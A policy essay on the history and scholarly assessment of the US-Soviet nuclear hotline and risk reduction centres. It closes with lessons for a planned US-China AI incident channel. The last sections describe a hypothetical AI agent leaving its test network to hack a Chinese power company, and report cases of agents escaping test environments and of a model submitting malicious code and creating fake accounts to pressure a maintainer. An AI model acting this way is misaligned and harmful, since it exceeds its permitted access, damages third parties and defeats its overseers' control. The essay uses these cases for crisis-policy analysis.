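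The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which apply the same idea to missiles, began as a more ambitious plan. In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for nuclear incidents, stay in contact during acts of nuclear terrorism and discuss each side's doctrine and forces. The agreement the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was much narrower. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower scope, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that American negotiators had proposed several roles and that the Soviets insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

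The United States set up its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, and the Soviet Union set up its own in the defence ministry. The centres opened on 1 April 1988 and were connected by fax over satellite circuits separate from the hotline's. Their first task was to send the advance notices of missile launches required by the 1971 accidents agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Either side could also send other messages as a sign of "good will". According to the account published with the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres do not replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy and have no role in managing crises.

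The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres were soon much busier than the hotline. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRC) 10th Anniversary* (1998) quotes an American official as saying that the American centre exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with the Soviet Union in 1988. Historians know of 43 messages between the leaders over the hotline from 1963 to 1991, so the centres handled about forty times as many in nine months. By 1997 the American centre was sending and receiving 15,000 notifications a year, though by then it also served many other countries.

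These figures measure different kinds of work. A duty officer can send a launch notice in an agreed format without asking anyone senior, while a hotline message takes up the time of two leaders. If tests count, the hotline carried more traffic than the centres did in 1988, since its operators sent a test message every hour, or nearly 9,000 a year. A large number of notices also doesn't prove that the centres prevented anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who think highly of the centres, concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

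In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. When radar crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe a notice through Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre would have prevented the scare. This is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry.

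The United States went to DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001, after the terrorist attacks. A military link at the Pentagon was down, so the State Department used its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". When American forces went to the same level in October 1973, Kissinger wanted to shock Moscow and sent no such message.

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) counts launch notices among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, now that no treaty limits American and Russian nuclear forces.

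### Would the hotline survive a nuclear war?

Strategists had hoped the hotline could help to limit or end a nuclear war. No such war occurred, so the lack of messages does not show whether the hotline would have helped. Miller quotes a Harvard University group's 1983 warning that the link might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

The government had taken some precautions by then. According to the Pentagon's 1977 paper, the main circuit used two transatlantic cables to London and separate routes onward to Moscow, and a second circuit ran through Rome. If the Pentagon terminal failed, operators could move to the White House or to an alternate command centre near Fort Ritchie in Maryland, where they tested the equipment once a month. The upgrade agreed in 1984 provided for two satellite links and one cable link.

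These changes made the hotline much more resistant to bulldozers, manhole fires and ordinary breakdowns, but gave it less protection against nuclear weapons. The satellite signals still travelled overland between the terminals and earth stations near Washington and Moscow, so an attack on the two capitals could have destroyed several routes at once. The White House's 1985 directive required a link that would work "under all conditions including crisis situations", but set no standard for surviving a nuclear attack.

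Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of nuclear command systems, reviewed the link in 1991, after the new equipment entered service. He found that it was "not designed to survive or function in a war environment" and could not keep Moscow and Washington connected throughout a strategic nuclear exchange. He thought this was inexcusable, because a sturdier link would cost almost nothing compared with its potential value.

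## What scholars say the hotline achieved

Ball judged the hotline by how well it would work in a nuclear war. Scholars studying its use in real crises have had little earlier work to build on. In 2017, when Simon and Simon wrote about the Six-Day War, they knew of no study of the hotline's role in any crisis. Most earlier judgements took up a few pages in books on other subjects.

Scholars now hold four main views of the hotline. Some see it as a fast link that lowers the risk of inadvertent war, and others see it as a symbol whose use conveys urgency or good will. Simon and Simon argue that it lets distrustful leaders act for a time as if they trusted each other. Miller regards it as a neutral channel that can calm or inflame a crisis. These views overlap, and some scholars have held more than one.

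### A fast link between enemies

The reasoning behind the first view predates the hotline. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union could both lose from a war that began in false alarm, panic or misunderstanding. They could also both lose if a third party drew them into a war, which was the main danger in 1967 and 1973. Each therefore gained from making such a war less likely, even while arming against the other.

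Schelling wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He suspected that the interest would be harder to see if the two sides pretended to trust each other. His models were ancient despots who hated one another but exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even swapped spies so that each court could get authentic information about the other.

Schelling never lost his enthusiasm for communication between enemies. Miller quotes him as saying in 1966 that probably no measure mattered more to arms control than making sure enemies could still talk once a war had begun. But by 1984 Schelling was disappointed that governments had added so little to the hotline, which he had hoped would be a first step.

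Ball also belongs in this group. In *Close Calls*, the communication scholars Taylor and Bean (2022) review the hotline literature and cite his account of a dispute over whether Washington should have used the line in 1980, when an American intercontinental missile exploded at its base in Arkansas. The planners of 1963 had worried about events like an unexplained explosion at a missile site, but officials still could not agree that this one called for a message.

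The best evidence that speed mattered comes from October 1962, before the line existed, and from June 1967. The case is weaker for later years because, as Simon and Simon say in their 2020 article, both governments' diplomatic communications were as fast as the hotline or faster by the late 1960s. They write that, with one exception, leaders used the line when quicker channels were available. The exception is presumably 1967, which accounts for nearly half of all known Cold War hotline messages. Speed can therefore explain the line's busiest week, but not why Nixon, Brezhnev and Carter kept using it.

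### A symbol, but of what?

If the leaders had faster channels, they may have chosen the hotline for what using it would signal. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states form impressions of one another, suggested in 1970 that using it added emphasis to a message. Haraldur Egilsson thought that activating the line was enough to convey urgency. Simon and Simon used to hold a similar view. In 2003 they saw the line as a sign of cooperative intentions, and in 2017 they saw it as a sign of good will.

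In *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (Clingendael, 2006), Egilsson argues that governments have come to value hotlines more for the prestige they bring and less for their usefulness in a crisis. As Taylor and Bean summarise him, a hotline can help to manage crises, calm public fear of accidental war, and show how two governments stand with each other. It also reinforces the idea that states are the rightful owners of nuclear weapons. Of these functions, only crisis management requires anyone to send a message.

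Kissinger's explanation of the 1971 message supports the symbolic view, since he knew the line was slower and chose it to convey urgency. The Soviet reaction to Carter's 1977 arms-control letter is better evidence, because it came from the receiving side. The letter was friendly, but its arrival on the emergency line alarmed the Soviets.

That episode also exposes a weakness in the idea. Using the hotline seems to have made Moscow take a message more seriously without showing whether the message was friendly. A threat sent over an emergency line is more frightening than the same threat sent through an embassy, and an apology is more convincing.

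Frequent use of the hotline also weakens the emphasis it gives a message. In 2017 Simon and Simon worried about Kosygin's remark at Glassboro that Johnson could use the line whenever he liked. They reasoned that once ordinary channels became as fast, the hotline would have only symbolic value, and casual use would reduce that too.

### Acting as if they trusted each other

In 2020 Simon and Simon offered a more ambitious theory. They thought existing accounts left out the leader receiving the message, who still needs a reason to believe it. A leader who doubts an ambassador's assurance has no obvious reason to accept the same words from a teleprinter.

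Simon and Simon used role theory, from sociology, to explain this. Role theorists explain people's behaviour by the roles they take in a situation and the expectations attached to those roles. One person can push another into a new role by changing his own, which sociologists call altercasting. For example, someone who stops arguing with a colleague and asks for her advice invites her to act as an adviser.

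On this theory, a leader who uses the hotline stops playing the role of a suspicious rival and acts as though he trusts the other leader, who then feels some pressure to do the same. Simon and Simon define trust as accepting that another person could harm you, because you expect that he won't. They argue that the leaders need not feel this trust, since acting as if they did has the same consequences for behaviour.

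This trust covers little more than the belief that neither side wants to start a nuclear war. It lasts no longer than the crisis, and it can end sooner if a leader's words and actions stop matching.

Simon and Simon trace the hotline's special meaning to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had falsely promised Kennedy that he would put no missiles in Cuba, and in their view this discredited every channel that had carried the promise. The two men then ended the crisis with a bargain that each had to trust the other to keep. The hotline gave their successors a channel without that history of deceit. Both sides expected leaders not to lie on it, though there were no rules for punishing those who did.

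The theory sets three conditions:

- Both leaders see the situation as a crisis.
- Their messages stay private and pass only between the two of them.
- Personal trust between them is missing, has broken down, or may not stretch to a crisis.

Simon and Simon tested the theory on the wars of 1967 and 1973 by process tracing, which means using a case's documents to check whether each step in a proposed explanation took place. From earlier research on trust, they drew up a checklist that included hope, confidence, sharing information and asking for help as signs of trust, and suspicion, threats, hedging and withholding information as signs against it. They then judged which kind of sign dominated the leaders' exchanges.

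Kosygin had good reason to distrust Johnson in 1967. American aircraft had bombed North Vietnam in February 1965 while he was visiting Hanoi, and he did not answer Johnson personally for the next two years. His letter of 27 May 1967 held Johnson responsible in advance for any Israeli attack and threatened to help the victims. Nine days later, on the hotline, he dropped the accusations and threats and wrote of a duty that all great powers shared. Johnson answered in almost the same words. Simon and Simon regard this as altercasting, which means treating someone as if they hold a role to encourage them to act accordingly. By their checklist, Johnson's request on 10 June for help in reaching Syria is also a sign of trust.

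By 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev had built up trust through private letters and two summits, and Brezhnev had come to believe Nixon's private word over his public statements. Simon and Simon conclude that Brezhnev turned to the hotline that year only when trust failed elsewhere.

### Two good endings and two readings

Simon and Simon used the "method of agreement", in which a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for what else they have in common. Both of these crises ended well, but the wars of 1967 and 1973 had much in common besides the hotline. Both superpowers feared nuclear war, both could put some pressure on their allies, and Israel was winning by the end of each war. Without a case that ended badly for comparison, the method cannot show whether the hotline helped cause the good outcomes or was merely present.

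Separating the two would require a crisis in which leaders used the line and still fought, or a set of similar crises without it. Simon and Simon, aware of this, defend the design as suitable for early research and do not claim that trust alone ended either war.

Two messages from Brezhnev during the 1973 war drew different reactions from Washington, but they differed in content as well as channel. His letter of 24 October, sent through the embassy, threatened to send Soviet troops and led to a nuclear alert. His hotline message of 26 October made no such threat and led to promises of help. By then Egypt had also stopped asking for Soviet troops. It is hard to believe that Washington's reactions would have been reversed if Brezhnev had swapped the channels.

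Another difficulty is that Simon and Simon have interpreted Kosygin's opening message of 5 June in two ways. In 2017 they treated it as a possible diversion, and its appeal to the duty of great powers looked empty to them. In 2020 they read the message as his first move towards trust and saw the appeal as persuasion.

Both readings could be partly right, since a leader can want both peace and time. But the checklist can do little to settle the question. If acting as if one trusts looks just like trusting, a deceiver who wants to seem trusting will meet the same criteria as a sincere leader, and readers can't tell the two apart from the texts alone.

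The conditions are also easier to meet than they look. The third applies to almost any pair of leaders, because it covers those who have never trusted each other, those whose trust has broken down, and those who are unsure whether their trust will hold in a crisis. The exchanges only partly met the condition of privacy. On 8 June 1967 Soviet officials revealed that the leaders were using the line, and the White House confirmed it but kept the contents secret. Kissinger's part in the 1973 exchange also broke the privacy condition.

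Simon and Simon returned to the theory in 2024, using Carter's six exchanges. These are the closest thing to a comparison group because none concerned a superpower emergency. They found that each exchange broke at least one of the line's norms, and concluded that the line stops being an "island of trust" outside a real crisis. The tone of the exchanges did get worse, from the hopeful letter of 1977 to open anger over Afghanistan.

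One of the six fits the theory badly, though. In October 1978, Carter and Brezhnev wrote to each other about Lebanon in warm and respectful terms, and each asked the other for help. Under the theory, the line should not have had its effect in that exchange. A simpler explanation for the warm exchange and the angry ones is that both leaders wanted a ceasefire in Lebanon but wanted opposite things in Afghanistan.

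### When a reassurance deserves belief

Scholars disagree about the role of trust. Schelling thought the two sides could do without it, while Simon and Simon think the hotline provides it. In a 2014 Chatham House study that Miller quotes, Patricia Lewis and colleagues write that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end".

The problem is that a liar can often send the same reassurance. In an example with invented numbers, a leader believes there is a 20% chance that the other side is hostile, and then receives a reassurance. A peaceful sender would always send it, and a hostile one would send it 90% of the time, because the lie is easy and useful.

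In 100 such cases, all 80 peaceful senders would send the reassurance, and so would 18 of the 20 hostile ones. Of those 98 reassurances, 18 would be lies, so after receiving one, the leader should lower his estimate of the chance of hostility only from 20% to about 18%.

Now suppose the leader can easily check the claim. A hostile sender who expects to be caught might risk the lie only 20% of the time. Then 4 hostile senders and 80 peaceful ones send the message, and the chance of hostility falls to 4 in 84, or about 5%. The table also includes a middle case and a more suspicious leader, who initially puts the chance of hostility at 50%.

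| Illustration: how often a hostile sender would send the reassurance | Belief in hostility afterwards, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (a lie is easy) | 18% | 47% |
| 60% (a lie is awkward) | 13% | 38% |
| 20% (a lie is easily caught) | 5% | 17% |

Johnson's remark of 6 June 1967 that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were belongs in the bottom row of the table, because Moscow could check their positions with its own ships. This is close to Schelling's example of despots exchanging spies, in which each side is better off because the other can observe it.

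Kosygin's own explanation suggests that Soviet checking and Johnson's word both mattered. Simon and Simon report that he told the Egyptian ambassador he did not believe the story of an American attack, because Soviet intelligence had noticed no unusual activity and Johnson had given his personal assurance. He was also easy to persuade. In their 2017 article, Simon and Simon say he had never believed Egypt's accusation, so his initial suspicion was probably well below 20%.

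The trust theory is a claim about the middle row. A message that a leader can't check may still deserve more belief on the hotline if a hostile sender would hesitate to lie there. He might hesitate because a discovered lie would ruin a channel he expected to need again. How much he would hesitate depends on how much he valued the line, and Simon and Simon have again given two answers. In 2017 they wrote that Moscow attached no special significance to it, but in 2024 they argued that Brezhnev valued it so highly that he kept answering Carter mainly to preserve it.

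An honest sender can also lose credibility when the recipient checks a message. When Johnson passed on Israel's assurances on 10 June, Kosygin could check them through Damascus and dispute them. Miller observes that this made Johnson look either badly informed or deceitful. It is much safer for a leader to vouch for his own forces than for another country's army.

### "Simply a conduit"

Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit" and argues that its effect depends on what leaders send. His main example is 10 June 1967, when in his judgement the hotline briefly intensified the crisis. He quotes McNamara, who recalled Kosygin's message as saying, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war". McNamara was exaggerating, but his paraphrase shows how the message struck one of the men who had to answer it. Miller's other examples are Kissinger using the line to apply pressure in 1971 and Carter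 using it to protest over Afghanistan.

Miller also thinks a hotline can do unintended harm. It encourages haste, and it can make a position too clear when some ambiguity might let a leader back down without embarrassment. It also shuts out most of the government, including people who may know more than the leader does. Simon and Simon add that the superpowers could decide their allies' fate without consulting them. Miller still regards hotlines as an insurance policy worth having.

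His account fits the known messages better than the others do, because it allows for both the *Liberty* message and the ultimatum two days later. But it explains less, because if the hotline were a neutral conduit, the friendly letter sent over it in 1977 should not have alarmed anyone. The simplest fix is to combine Miller's view with Jervis's, so that a message's content determines whether it calms or inflames, and sending it over the hotline strengthens the effect.

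Taylor and Bean raise the more basic problem that scholars have never agreed on a standard for judging whether a hotline has worked. Someone who thinks its purpose is to remove misunderstandings will count Kosygin's message of 10 June as a misuse. A deterrence theorist may count it as a success, because deterrence requires a government to make its threats clear, and Kosygin did. The fighting then stopped, as he had asked.

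### Three crises without the line

One way around this problem is to ask what would probably have happened in the strongest cases without the hotline. For the comparison to be fair, only the hotline should be missing, and the embassies, the telephones and the United Nations should still be available.

Before Johnson sent his hotline message about the attack on the *Liberty* on 8 June 1967, an American official had warned the Soviet embassy by telephone. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, so the telephone warning had apparently not reached him.

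Without the hotline, Kosygin would have heard from Washington later. In the meantime, his navy or the Egyptians might have told him that American warplanes were heading for Egypt, but not why. This could have caused a clash only if Soviet or Egyptian forces had reacted very quickly, because the aircraft were already turning back. Most likely, Moscow would have been suspicious for a few hours. Nasser would also not have received the explanation from a source he trusted.

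The exchange of 10 June is harder to judge. Washington had begun pressing Israel the evening before. Israel had nearly finished taking the Golan Heights, which Miller considers at least part of the reason the crisis eased. Israel would therefore probably have stopped that day even without the exchange. If Kosygin had sent his threat through diplomats, whose communications were still slow in 1967, Johnson might have read it after the fighting ended.

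What Moscow would have done in those hours without the hotline is much less certain. Simon and Simon describe intense arguments among the Soviet leaders about how to defend Syria. Johnson's answer left 51 minutes after Kosygin's message and told them what Washington was doing about Israel. Without it, they might have waited, or begun visible military preparations that the Americans would have felt obliged to match. This is the strongest case in the record for the hotline having prevented escalation. But the hotline had also carried the ultimatum that led Johnson to move the Sixth Fleet, so part of the danger would have been absent without it too.

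The case that the hotline made a difference is weakest for the messages of 26–27 October 1973. Brezhnev could have sent his appeal on behalf of the Egyptian Third Army through Dobrynin's embassy, which was usually faster. Kissinger was already threatening Israel that evening, and Egypt supplied the proposal that made a convoy possible. Simon and Simon themselves date the ceasefire to 26 October, so the final hotline messages can hardly have caused it.

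On 28 October, Brezhnev sent Nixon a long complaint outside the hotline about the loss of confidence between them. Simon and Simon could reply that he no longer trusted ordinary channels and might not have written at all without the hotline, but this letter makes that doubtful.

### Prevention, reassurance, signalling and pressure

The amount of credit scholars give the hotline varies widely depending on which achievement they have in mind. The largest claim, that it prevented escalation, has the least support. Taylor and Bean quote Egilsson's judgment that in 1967 the line cleared up misunderstandings that could otherwise have led to escalation. In 2017 Simon and Simon gave most of the credit for the outcome of 10 June 1967 to level-headed Americans. In 2020 they presented the hotline as one of several explanations, alongside deterrence and the superpowers' control of their allies.

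Eszter Simon has since gone further in an article for general readers, *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?*, crediting the line with helping to keep the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971 and the Lebanese fighting of 1978 from becoming global wars. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Nixon sent his message after Moscow had passed on India's first assurance about West Pakistan. In 1978 neither superpower was threatening to fight the other.

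Simon also writes that in 1984 a Soviet missile went off course over the Barents Sea towards Hamburg, and that a hotline message from Moscow kept the West from misreading it. She quotes no text and names no source, so the story needs corroboration. If confirmed, it would be the only known case of the line being used to explain a stray weapon, and the two governments had agreed a secret code for almost exactly that situation. Simon also puts the number of Cold War uses at about 18, whereas she and Agnes Simon had counted 11 known episodes in 2017. The higher figure may include messages that other historians have not seen.

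The claim that the hotline provided reassurance has much wider support. Egilsson says it did so in 1967, as do Simon and Simon, and even Miller sees Johnson trying to reassure Moscow in that week's messages. The evidence is strongest where a leader described something he controlled and the other side could check, as with the American carriers, and weakest where he vouched for an ally, as Johnson did in 1967 and Nixon in 1973.

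Scholars broadly agree that using the hotline signalled that a matter was serious, but they disagree about whether it also signalled good will. The Soviet complaint of 1977 is direct evidence that Moscow noticed the choice of channel. The evidence that Moscow saw the choice as friendly comes mostly from the wording of messages that were friendly anyway.

Celebratory accounts say least about the use of the hotline to apply pressure, though the texts document it well. Miller and the 2017 article by Simon and Simon both stress this use and doubt that it made anyone safer. Nixon drew a slightly firmer promise about West Pakistan in 1971, but Carter got nothing over Cuba or Afghanistan. Simon now writes that every use of the line was "conciliatory rather than aggressive" and that both sides saw using it as a confession of weakness, although her own earlier article calls Kosygin's message of 10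 June 1967 an ultimatum.

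## What the record implies for AI crisis channels

An AI crisis channel is a standing link through which governments could notify, question or reassure each other during an emergency involving AI systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up. They have said very little about how it would work, and as of early December no working link appears to exist.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

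For more than two years after May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI, according to a commentary on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The American AI company Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could pose a global cyber risk, and American officials said before the trip that they would explore a new channel of communication, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but did not say what those were. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to work out best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor.

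Bessent made a firmer proposal on 20 September, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept the talks separate from export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen. They had similarly offered the hotline separately from general disarmament in December 1962. China accepted the alert proposal in less than a week, whereas the Soviet Union took almost four months to accept the hotline.

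On 25 September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's text from the next day says "AI incidents" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government gave the channel one sentence, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, adds no detail. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

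In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which is close to the hotline's original purpose. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

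The hotline's founding memorandum was also vague, but it came with a technical annex, and the link opened ten weeks after the signing. Washington and Beijing appear to have published nothing comparable in the ten weeks since the September announcement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails. That needs better confirmation, because Xinhua's article mentions no such agreement. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen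 he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Both governments at least describe the danger in similar terms. Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because AI might escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The leaders may meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

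### Calls that went unanswered

Washington and Beijing already have crisis links, and their history is discouraging. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the two foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between the presidents in April 1998. The article describes the Moscow hotline as a successful model that the superpowers used "dozens of times", a figure that is right only if it counts messages rather than crises.

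Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls to China went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries have a separate Defense Telephone Link, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left that link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023 during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

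Part of the trouble may be that these are telephones, so a call fails if nobody senior is willing to take it. The Moscow teleprinter printed whatever arrived. A written link with a permanent staff would at least get the message to someone on the other side, but it would not guarantee an answer, as Carter found when Brezhnev ignored his warning about Poland in December 1980.

The more fundamental reasons are political. A commentary in China-US Focus criticizes Americans for stressing how to manage a crisis after it has begun, while China wants the United States not to provoke one. An official who thinks this way may believe a dependable crisis line makes provocation safer for the other side. He also has a reason not to answer, because silence makes the incident worse for whoever caused it. Crisis Group nevertheless thinks making better use of the existing lines may be the most promising option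 in some cases. It also suggests that expanded defence talks could include joint crisis simulations.

### What the proposals would carry

Proposals for AI hotlines differ mainly in what the hotlines would carry. An earlier study by Christian Ruhl for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considers hotlines as protection against global catastrophes in general. An article in Lawfare applies the idea to AI incidents. It argues that most precautions try to prevent accidents, but a layered defence also needs a way to respond when prevention fails. The channel it proposes would carry emergency messages, as the Moscow hotline did.

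Logogram proposes a dedicated channel because existing channels lack people who can judge what an AI incident means. A general's interpreter can translate a sentence about a runaway AI agent without knowing whether it is alarming. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents, and diplomatic cables may be too slow.

Other authors give priority to regular contact. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".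 Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, Catalink, to build a more resilient global system for crisis communications. Ball had found that the Moscow line lacked such resilience.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* describes a slower process than a hotline, in which the two countries would collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, look for patterns and correct the faults. Aviation authorities learn from near misses in a similar way. Such a system could be valuable even if it never carried an urgent message.

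Only an alert would help in the first hour of an emergency, but an alert depends on preparation that the slower proposals would provide. Because such preparation was skipped, Johnson addressed the Soviet premier as "Comrade Kosygin" in 1967, which did no harm. Confusion over whether an "SI incident" is the same as an "AI incident" could do real harm, and the two governments have already used different words to announce their channel.

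### An agent leaves its test network

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can break into computers. The test network is supposed to be sealed off, but one machine on it can reach the internet. The agent finds that machine, and a few hours later it has broken into the systems of an electricity company in eastern China, copied passwords and created new accounts.

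This is plausible. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In a separate case in July 2026, during a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model did not need to break out because the testers had left internet access on.

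Staff at the two companies would see signs of the incident before either government did. The American company's engineers might see that the agent had reached the internet but not know whose machines it had entered. The electricity company's security staff might see an intruder coming from rented servers abroad, without knowing that it was an AI agent or that nobody had sent it. If the Chinese side found the break-in first, officials there could spend hours assuming that American intelligence was preparing to sabotage the power supply.

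Once the company calls Washington, an American official has to decide what to tell Beijing. The following table sorts the likely statements by whether Washington could truthfully make them in the first hour and whether Beijing could check them.

| Statement | Could Washington say it truthfully? | Could Beijing check it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's AI agent broke in | Yes, as the company's report | In part, by matching server addresses to its own logs |
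| The agent used these accounts and passwords | In part, from the company's records | Yes, on the affected machines |
| The company cut it off at 2:10 p.m. | Yes, as the company's report | In part, by seeing whether the activity stopped |
| It entered no other Chinese systems | No | Only by a long search |
| No copy is still running anywhere | Probably not | No |
| The US government did not order this | Only after asking the agencies that run secret operations | No |

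Beijing would most want to hear the last statement, but that denial is also the hardest to support. It would be weak evidence, because an American spy agency caught in the act would want to send the same message. The duty officer sending it might not know whether it was true, because governments keep their hacking operations secret from most of their own officials.

The technical details are more useful. An officer can hand over server addresses, account names and file fingerprints, which are short codes that identify a file exactly. Details that the Chinese defenders have not yet found are the most convincing, because a spy agency that revealed them would lose a working way into the network.

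Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In this example, Chinese officials initially think an American spying operation and a genuine accident are equally likely. Washington would manage to send a list of undiscovered entry points within the hour 60% of the time after a genuine accident, but only 10% of the time after a spying operation. If the list arrives, Chinese officials should lower their estimate of spying from 50% to about 14%. If only a denial arrives, they should raise it to about 69%, because an honest sender would more often have included the list. A bare reassurance can therefore do harm once a government expects such details.

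An honest company may need a day to reconstruct what its agent did, so the first message should be modest. Washington could report that a company had lost control of an agent, attach whatever addresses it had, admit that it did not know how far the agent had got, and promise another message at a stated time. Washington should also say which facts came from the company.

Sharing the details is also risky. If the agent used an unknown flaw in widely sold software, describing the flaw would give Chinese intelligence a way to break into American networks until someone fixed it. The officer might then send the list of accounts and leave out the flaw.

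In Beijing, the message would first have to reach people who could act on the list, such as the duty staff of China's national computer emergency response team. It would also have to reach the leadership's advisers on retaliation before they settled on an explanation. So far, trade and finance officials have handled the negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Those officials can agree to a channel, but a commerce ministry is not a suitable recipient for a list of compromised power-company accounts sent at night. In 1995, Norway sent notice of a rocket launch to Russia's foreign ministry, and it never reached the Russian radar crews.

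If a Chinese company's AI agent were inside an American network, the gaps would be much the same. American officials would probably doubt that the company had acted without its government, and Chinese officials could raise the same doubt about American AI companies that work for the Pentagon.

### The hotline and an AI channel compared

The last column of this table separates what Cold War evidence supports from what is only an analogy.

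| Feature | Hotline, 1963–1991 | AI incident channel | Basis for the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of the sender | A head of government approved each message | A duty officer could send an agreed notice | Evidence: the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers worked this way from 1988 |
| Speed of the staff | People caused most of the delay | Officials would also wait for a company's facts | Evidence that people are slow; analogy for how fast an agent acts |
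| Checkability | Soviet ships could watch American carriers | Defenders could check logs, but not motives | Evidence that checkable claims help; analogy for which software claims persuade |
| Source of the facts | The sender's forces, or an ally | Mostly a private company | Analogy: a company resembles an ally only in part |
| Kind of message | Letters between leaders | Technical notices first | Evidence that notices can become routine; analogy that they would calm an AI crisis |

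It would make more sense to send the technical notice at once than to wait for a president, and to involve the leaders only if officials on the receiving side still suspected an attack. A president's word carries more weight than a duty officer's, and Johnson's personal assurance about the American carriers mattered to Kosygin in 1967. But waiting takes time, and a president's message can itself cause alarm. Carter's friendly arms-control letter alarmed Moscow because it arrived on the emergency line, and a message from Trump to Xi about a hacked power company might alarm Beijing too.

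A faster link would not necessarily stop an AI agent that can try stolen passwords on many machines in less time than a person takes to draft a paragraph. Defenders in a hacked company would cut connections without waiting for a diplomatic message, just as American officers in November 1979 relied on their own sensors instead of asking Moscow. Officials would use the channel afterwards, while they decided who was responsible and whether to retaliate, which can take days. The exception is a break-in to military warning systems or nuclear command networks, where leaders might have only minutes to decide.

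The dependence on companies has no close Cold War precedent. The nearest is from June 1967, when Johnson vouched for Israel. An American official who vouched for a company would take a similar risk, because the company might be mistaken or might play down the damage to protect itself from lawsuits. The comparison works less well later in a crisis, because Washington can send investigators into an American company and order it to preserve its records, which it could not do to the Israeli army.

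A government cannot use a crisis channel to pass on a warning that an AI company has kept to itself. Requiring AI companies to warn their own government within an hour or two would therefore probably improve the channel more than any equipment. American officials seem to have recognised part of the problem. According to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as Stanciuc relays it, they planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

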